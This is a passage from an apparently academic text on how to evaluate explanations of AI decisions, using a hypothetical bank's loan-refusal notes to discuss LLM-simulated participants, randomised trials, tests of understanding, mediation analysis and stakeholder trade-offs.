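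Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, used adapted versions of five human experiments to test whether 14 models ranked explanations in the same order as people did. The scores did not have to match. In one of the original experiments, 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three dashboards to try to improve a model. They did best when the dashboard explained both the data and the model, next best when it explained only the data, and worst when it explained only the model.

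The rankings from 12 of the 14 language models correlated positively with the human ranking, but the confidence interval was entirely above zero for only five. A positive correlation is also weak evidence here, because three dashboards can be ranked in six ways, and three of those correlate positively with any given ranking. Random guessing would therefore produce a positive correlation half the time. The models may also share training data and therefore mistakes, so their positive results are not independent evidence.

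Kenny and colleagues explain when a ranking will be correct even if the scores are wrong. Suppose that 60% of people answer a question correctly without the bank's note and 64% with it. A language model simulating them scores 85% without the note and 87% with it. These scores are too high by 25 and 23 points, but the ranking is still correct because the errors differ by less than the true gap of 4 points. If the model had scored 84% with the note, the errors would have differed by 5 points and the ranking would have been wrong. Simulation is therefore least reliable when two explanations have similar effects, and researchers often need a test most in those cases.

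Even a correct ranking may not be enough, because the bank wants to know whether its note raises the correction rate by at least 10 percentage points. In this example, the model would estimate a gain of 2 points when the true gain was 4, so a bank with a threshold of 3 points would wrongly reject the note.

Other researchers have found differences that a ranking could hide. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared simulated participants with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's text and judgments. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even for a model trained specifically on data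 from psychological experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against people for every new use. A bank with a new kind of note would therefore still have to run a human study to check the model, which removes much of the saving.

Simulation is still useful before a study. The bank could have a language model take its quiz with the real note, with the placebic note and with no note. If the model gets full marks with the placebic note, the questions may be too easy or the placebo may give away the answers. If it fails with the real note, the note may lack the necessary information. *ConSim (2025)* similarly uses simulated users to approximate human studies and decide which are worth running.

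But no simulation can show that the explanation satisfied a stakeholder. Whether a refused applicant can judge the refusal depends on what she knows, how much time she has and whether she opens the letter. A language model told to play her has no loan at stake and no memory of an old car debt. At best, it can predict her response, and we can confirm the prediction only by observing her.

### Testing in a live service

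Once a note has done well in mock studies, the bank can test it on real decisions. If the note is for refused applicants, the bank can choose at random which of them receive the new version. Live services already run experiments of this kind. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* describes one in telemarketing, where researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents who worked with or without help from an AI chatbot.

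The bank can run the trial without first finding out which refusals were wrong. With enough applicants, random assignment will give both groups about the same share of errors, so the bank can compare how many errors each group gets corrected per 1,000 refusals. Suppose the old letter leads to 8 corrections and the new note must lead to at least 13. For 80% power, the bank needs about 6,500 refusals in each group. If it compared only the applicants it had wrongly refused, it would need about 5,100 per group, but it would have to recheck every file, more than 10,000 in total, to find them. The larger trial is probably cheaper, since the bank has to check only the decisions it reversed.

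Assigning individual files works less well for notes to loan officers, because an officer will apply what she learns from one note to files without notes, making the notes seem less useful than they are. The bank can assign whole branches instead, but the study must then be larger because of clustering.

A bank that plans to give the note to everyone can stagger its introduction and choose the order of the branches at random. The branches that are still waiting then show what would have happened without the note. Here are invented figures for the first month:

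| Errors corrected per 1,000 refusals | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Branches that introduce the note in April | 8 | 15 |
| Branches that introduce it later | 8 | 11 |

Corrections rose by seven in the branches with the note and by three in the branches without it, perhaps because a newspaper had reported on lending errors. The note's estimated effect is therefore (15 − 8) − (11 − 8) = 4 extra corrections, which is below the bank's target of five. A before-and-after comparison of only the branches with the note would have put the effect at seven, above the target. A real analysis would use more months and allow for chance.

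The effect may also change over time, as officers stop reading the notes after a few weeks or learn to use them better. *Discretion in the Loop (2025)*, which examines algorithm-assisted college advising, warns that people might rely on a decision aid differently if its rate of false alarms increased after a trial. It suggests recording what the algorithm recommended and how people interpreted and acted on it. The bank should keep these records too, and repeat the comparison if it changes its model.

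Random assignment means that some applicants will not receive the new note. Withholding it is easier to defend while the bank doesn't know whether it helps, since the note might confuse people or discourage justified appeals. Withholding obviously useful information, such as the deadline for requesting a review, is much harder to defend, so everyone should get that from the start.

If the law entitles applicants to an explanation, the bank also can't withhold it from the control group. That group must receive a version that meets the legal standard, so the trial can test only whether a different version works better. If the bank's current letter falls below that standard, the bank must replace it for everyone before the trial starts. Researchers should test bare refusals, soothing letters and planted errors only in mock studies, where nobody loses a real loan.

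Asking applicants for consent is difficult because anyone who hears that the bank is testing notes about errors will probably look for errors. An independent ethics committee might allow the bank to tell people afterwards, but it should require a rule for ending the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. If the new note works better, the bank should send it to the people who received the old letter and give them another chance to request a review.

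## Working out why an explanation succeeded or failed

Suppose the bank's live trial ends and the new note has not led to more corrected errors. Applicants may have misunderstood the note, or they may have understood it but met a reviewer who upheld every refusal. These problems have different fixes, so the bank needs to know what happened between sending the note and counting the corrections. It should also check this after a successful trial, because a note that works only by sounding friendly will work just as well when the refusal is wrong.

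### Testing what people understand

Researchers can test people's understanding by having them use it. Most of the tasks that Langer and colleagues collect fall into four kinds:

| Task | Question for a loan officer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What score would the model give this applicant? | Common sense may be enough to answer |
| Say what would change it | Would the score rise if she paid off her car loan? | An officer may know one factor but not how the factors combine |
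| Find the faults | For which applicants is the score least reliable? | An officer may repeat common complaints about AI |
| Describe how it works | How does the model arrive at a score? | Articulate people do better, and someone has to mark the answers |

Predictions are easy to mark, but an officer who assumes the model is sensible will predict many scores correctly without knowing anything about it. The test should therefore include files where the model departs from common sense. For example, the bank's model ignores missed rent, so an officer who expects missed rent to lower the score has misunderstood it.

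*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) used a form of fault-finding. Participants saw an AI's answer to a question about a picture, then rated how well the AI recognised shapes, colours and materials. Researchers can check the accuracy of such ratings if they know which of these the AI handles badly.

The bank should choose the task closest to what the stakeholder needs to do. An applicant with an error in her file needs to know whether correcting it would change the result. An officer deciding when to overrule the score needs to know where it fails.

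### Feeling that one understands

The illusion of explanatory depth, which He and colleagues suspected in their loan experiment, is people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

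Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had read explanations of an AI model. Participants acted as private lenders and studied a table of loan requests, where coloured cells showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

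| Average self-rating | 107 people online | 40 people with a researcher present |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing the model in writing | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting its output | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants felt they understood the model better once they had the explanations. But on average they answered only 2.66 of the 8 prediction questions correctly, and guessing would have produced about 1.9. Two-thirds of them lowered their ratings when they saw their results.

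People who worked with a researcher present became less confident earlier than the online group, when they had to describe the model. They spent 10.9 minutes on the description, while the online group spent 6.7. Having people explain a system before they rate their understanding may therefore produce more realistic ratings, but perhaps only if they make an effort. The study can't show how much the explanations taught anyone, because everyone who took the test had seen them.

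People don't always overestimate how well they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes a study in which explanations of a model's inner workings raised tested understanding but had no significant effect on felt understanding. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), how easy people found an explanation to understand matched how well they had grasped what it stated. According to the paper, people also read things into explanations that aren't specified there. A bank can reasonably ask applicants whether its note is easy to read, but it needs a test to find out whether they understand the model.

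### The same information in three formats

The format of an explanation can affect understanding too. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a study of 199 people in which interactive interfaces helped participants understand a graduate admissions algorithm better than static ones did.

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared three formats for explaining the Austrian employment algorithm, which the team used again in its later study of people's questions. In interviews, 30 people saw the same flowchart of how the system would classify a fictional job-seeker. Ten read written comments on it, ten heard a researcher explain it and could ask questions throughout, and ten clicked on parts of it to reveal text.

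The researchers looked for six signs of understanding from educational theory: explaining the system, interpreting it through examples or analogies, applying it to new cases, seeing it from different perspectives, empathising with others, and reflecting on one's own beliefs. Nobody showed all six, but several people showed as many as four in a single answer. People who read the comments had more difficulty than the others. People in the dialogue group talked more, and they interpreted, empathised and reflected more often.

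Schmude and colleagues suggest that the dialogue may have increased understanding, but the groups also differed in work background and age. Six of the ten people in the dialogue group were looking for work or worked for an employment agency or similar institution, compared with one of the ten who read the comments. The dialogue group's average age was about 50, compared with 33 for the other group. The researchers found that job-seekers tended to respond with empathy, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group. People who talk more also have more chances to show any of the six signs.

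The interviews are more informative about how understanding affects judgments of fairness. People who had struggled with the explanation gave superficial reasons; a car mechanic, for example, called a classification fair "because I was of the same opinion". Memory may have been part of the problem, since participants couldn't look back at the explanation. Others understood the system well but refused to call it fair or unfair, often because they thought an "objective" algorithm couldn't be either. They needed to know what fairness could mean for such a system, and more detail about the algorithm would not have helped.

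### House prices and counterfactual ranges

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether explanations improve both understanding and trust. They had 236 online participants estimate Dutch house prices with help from an AI, and randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

- no explanation;
- feature importance scores, which show how much each fact about the house affected the AI's prediction;
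- a point counterfactual, which gives one set of changes to the house that would have lowered the prediction by 50,000;
- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for those changes instead of a single value.

In the first 20 trials, people saw a house's details, the AI's prediction and any explanation, and then estimated the true price. In the next 20, they saw only the details and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. In the last 30, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI, and more accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

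| Compared with no explanation | Feature importance | Point counterfactual | Interval counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in price estimates made with the AI's help (standardised) | −0.097 (p = 0.163) | −0.123 (p = 0.079) | −0.164 (p < 0.05) |
| Error in predicting the AI's output | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Letting the AI decide, all details visible | No significant difference | No significant difference | More often (p < 0.01) |
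| Letting the AI decide, three of ten details hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Röber and colleagues treat the price estimates as a measure of model understanding and the choice of the AI as demonstrated trust. Only interval explanations significantly improved both compared with no explanation. Their effect on choosing the AI was large, with a coefficient of 3.99 on the log-odds scale. However, the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Interval explanations reduced the error by only 0.04 more than point explanations did, and the standard error of the point estimate is about 0.07. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that interval explanations are clearly superior.

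The price estimates, like the choices, may measure reliance on the AI rather than understanding of it. The AI's prediction was on the screen, and in the final trials people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. Someone could have reduced her error by moving her estimate closer to the AI's figure, without learning anything about the model. The results therefore may not show that the ranges helped people understand the AI, or that this understanding led them to rely on it.

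No explanation significantly improved people's ability to predict the AI's output, which is a more direct test of understanding. Understanding may still have increased by an amount too small to detect, but the experiment provides little evidence that this led to greater reliance. The researchers also did not test whether people who understood more relied more.

### How much of the effect passes through understanding

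Mediation analysis divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Suppose the bank's note raises applicants' scores on a seven-point test of understanding by 0.5 points. Among applicants who received the same letter, each extra point of understanding goes with 0.4 points more satisfaction with the bank's account of the refusal. The part that appears to pass through understanding is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 points. If the note raises satisfaction by 0.25 points in total, 0.05 points are left over for other routes:

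0.25 = (0.5 × 0.4) + 0.05

The bank might report that 80% of the note's effect came from better understanding, but this figure could be completely wrong. The bank randomised only who received the note, so people who understood more may also differ in other ways that affect their satisfaction. *Representation Learning for Semiparametric Causal Mediation Analysis under No Essential Heterogeneity* (2026) makes the general point that randomising a treatment does not remove this kind of confounding.

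Here is an invented example in which half of the applicants are patient and half are in a hurry:

| | Understanding | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried, without the note | 3.0 | 4.00 |
| Patient, without the note | 5.0 | 4.80 |
| Hurried, with the note | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| Patient, with the note | 5.5 | 5.05 |

In this example, patient people understand more and are easier to satisfy, but understanding itself has no effect on satisfaction. The note raises everyone's satisfaction by 0.25 points because it is polite. With or without the note, patient people score 2 points higher on understanding and 0.8 points higher on satisfaction, or 0.4 points of satisfaction per point of understanding. A bank that hadn't recorded who was patient would therefore attribute 0.20 points of satisfaction to understanding when the true figure is zero.

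Errors in measuring understanding can have the opposite effect. If a fifth of the variation in test scores is random noise, a true increase of 0.5 points of satisfaction per point of understanding will appear to be 0.4. The explanation's whole effect on satisfaction could then come through understanding, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Truss and colleagues ran a mediation analysis in their study of charts. The written explanations raised understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of understanding was associated with 0.682 points more trust. Better understanding therefore appeared to account for 0.239 points (95% interval 0.115 to 0.380) of the 0.255-point gain in trust. An earlier study with 63 people and a different language model gave a similar result, 0.254 points of a 0.299-point gain.

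But people rated their own understanding and trust, with one question for each, and anyone who liked the text may have given higher answers to both. The data also fit the opposite order fairly well, with trust coming first and making people feel that they understood. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, in that case, about 0.22 of the 0.35-point gain in understanding would pass through trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a causal mechanism. The similar result from the earlier study doesn't help much, because that study used the same design and had the same weakness.

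Researchers can report how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change their conclusion. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) develops methods for doing this in randomised trials. In the bank's case, if differences in patience made up 0.1 of the 0.4, understanding would account for 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points of the effect. If patience made up 0.3, understanding would account for only 0.05 points.

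A second experiment that changes understanding directly would provide better evidence. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) suggests designs that randomise both the treatment and the intermediate step. The bank could give a short lesson about the model to a random half of the applicants who got the note and a random half of those who didn't. Suppose the lesson raises understanding by one point but satisfaction by only 0.1. The note's 0.5-point gain in understanding would then account for about 0.05 points of its effect on satisfaction, not 0.20.

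*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) proposes a three-group design for experiments on imaginary profiles. If the bank adapted it, every group would contain people with and without the note. In the first group, a random selection of people would also get the lesson, and then everyone would rate their satisfaction. The second group would only take the test of understanding, and the third would only rate their satisfaction. Nobody would do both the test and the rating, so a difficult test couldn't annoy people before they rated the bank.

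The lesson could still affect satisfaction in other ways, for instance by making people feel that the bank had made an effort for them. The bank can reduce this problem by giving everyone else an equally long lesson on something irrelevant, such as how it stores documents. It should also check that the lesson teaches the same things as the note, because learning something different about the model might have a different effect.

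### Finding the step that failed

Langer and colleagues propose diagnosing a failure by starting with the desideratum and working back to the method that produced the explanation. In their example, users want a system to produce fair outputs. The evaluator first establishes what these users mean by fair. She then works out what they would need to understand to judge it, such as how much race influences the outputs or how the system treats different groups. The results of a study can then suggest what to change:

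| What the study finds | Probable fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Users can judge fairness, and the outputs are fair | None | Nothing, but check whether users could already judge it without the explanation |
| Users can judge fairness, and the outputs are unfair | The system | The system, using what the explanation revealed |
| Users can't judge fairness, although the explanation contains what they need | The presentation, or the conditions in which people read it | The wording, the format or the time allowed |
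| Users can't judge fairness, and the explanation omits what they need | The choice of information, or the method | The information, or the method if it can't supply that information |
| Users understand what the evaluator intended but still can't judge fairness | The evaluator's idea of what they need to understand | The target, perhaps by explaining what fairness means in this case |

The last row applies to the people in the Austrian study who understood the algorithm but didn't think that fairness could apply to it.

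To use the table, researchers have to measure each step separately. Suppose the bank's officers judge whether a set of refusals is fair. Half are unfair because the model penalises certain postcodes where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Here are invented results for two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who know that the model uses postcodes | 35% | 95% |
| Officers who can predict how a different postcode would change the score | 30% | 85% |
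| Fairness judgments that are correct | 52% | 54% |

Both notes fail, since guessing would produce 50% correct judgments. Most officers with note A don't know that the model uses postcodes, so the bank should check whether the note mentions this clearly. Officers with note B know how the model treats postcodes but apparently don't see why it matters. A sentence about the link between postcodes and ethnicity might help them more than further detail about the model.

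This diagnosis is still a hypothesis. The bank can test it by adding the sentence and showing the revised note to new officers. If their judgments don't improve, the fault is probably somewhere else, or more than one step has failed.

### Effects that bypass understanding

The procedure assumes that explanations satisfy desiderata by improving understanding, which Langer and colleagues consider crucial to satisfying them in general. But explanations can have effects that don't depend on understanding. In the small nutrition-app study, placebic explanations seemed to increase trust in the algorithm, and the residents in the Vienna study trusted their carbon-footprint tool mainly because of who had built it. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra explanatory material may simply make a system feel more trustworthy. An explanation might also change decisions before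 anyone reads it, if officers take more care because they know applicants will see the reasons.

The assumption is more plausible for epistemic satisfaction, since an applicant can't tell from an empty note whether her refusal was fair. But trust in a source can sometimes replace understanding. If an applicant learns that a competent and independent auditor has checked the model for bias, she has good grounds for believing that it is fair, even if she has no idea how it works. The assumption is too strong for a substantial desideratum such as acceptance, because officers may accept a model for many reasons unrelated to understanding it.

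Evaluators should therefore consider the results for understanding and for the desideratum together:

| | Desideratum better satisfied | Desideratum no better satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding improved** | Understanding may be the route; change it directly to find out | Look for an obstacle later on, such as an unfair system or a careless reviewer |
| **Understanding did not improve** | Look for another route, or for a flaw in the test of understanding | Change the information or the method |

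The house-price experiment belongs in the bottom left cell if predicting the AI's output is the right test of understanding and people needed to rely on the AI more. A placebic note can help distinguish the two possibilities in that cell. If it works as well as the real note, the information in the real note is probably not responsible for the effect. If only the real note works, people may have learned something that the test missed.

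An explanation can help people without improving their understanding. If a note improves officers' decisions only because it makes the officers pause, the benefit is real, but the bank could get it more easily by adding a pause.

### When one desideratum gains and another loses

Even an explanation that people understand can satisfy one desideratum while undermining another. For example, extra information about an automated hiring system increased perceived transparency but reduced acceptance. A researcher who had measured only one of these outcomes would have recommended or advised against the information depending on which one they measured.

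These results don't contradict each other, since people may have seen the system more clearly and disliked what they saw. To find out whether the lower acceptance is a loss, researchers need to know whether the system deserved to be accepted. They could test the same kind of information with a sound selection system and a faulty one. Here are invented results:

| Average acceptance (out of 5) | Without the information | With the information |
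|---|---|---|
| Sound system | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Faulty system | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Average acceptance across both systems falls from 3.4 to 2.8, but nearly all of the fall comes from the faulty system, so the information is helping people tell the two apart. If acceptance had fallen to 2.8 for each system, the information would have put people off automated selection without helping them judge it.

A single stakeholder can also have conflicting desiderata. Langer and colleagues give the example of a company that wants acceptance but also has to comply with a law requiring transparency. Conflicts are harder to resolve when different people gain and lose. Suppose the bank tests a more detailed note that also makes the model easier to game. As before, a panel values each corrected error at £600:

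| Who is affected | Change per 1,000 refusals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused applicants | 10 more errors corrected | +£6,000 |
| The bank | Cost of the notes and extra reviews | −£3,000 |
| The bank | One more person games the model, gets a loan and defaults | −£3,000 |

Applicants gain £6,000 and the bank loses £6,000, but the total is zero, which makes the note look pointless. The total also depends heavily on how much the panel values each correction. It would be −£2,000 at £400 per correction and +£4,000 at £1,000.

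The bank should report the results for each stakeholder separately, with the number of people affected and the uncertainty, before combining them. It needs an equivalence test before it can say that a group was unharmed. Before the study, it should also say which desiderata are minimum requirements. If the law entitles applicants to enough information to challenge a refusal, the bank can't withhold that information even if the costs exceed the benefits. Where trade-offs are allowed, someone other than the bank should help decide them, because the bank pays the costs while applicants receive most of the benefit.

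Sometimes the bank can reduce a conflict by giving different stakeholders different explanations. Langer and colleagues expect people affected by a decision to care more about whether the system treated them fairly as individuals, and regulators to care about fairness more generally. An applicant who sees the debts and income the bank has recorded for her can find an error without learning the model's exact weights, which would help someone game it. The regulator can inspect those weights. The bank would have to test each explanation with the people who will use it, because applicants' success in finding errors is no evidence that the regulator can detect discrimination.
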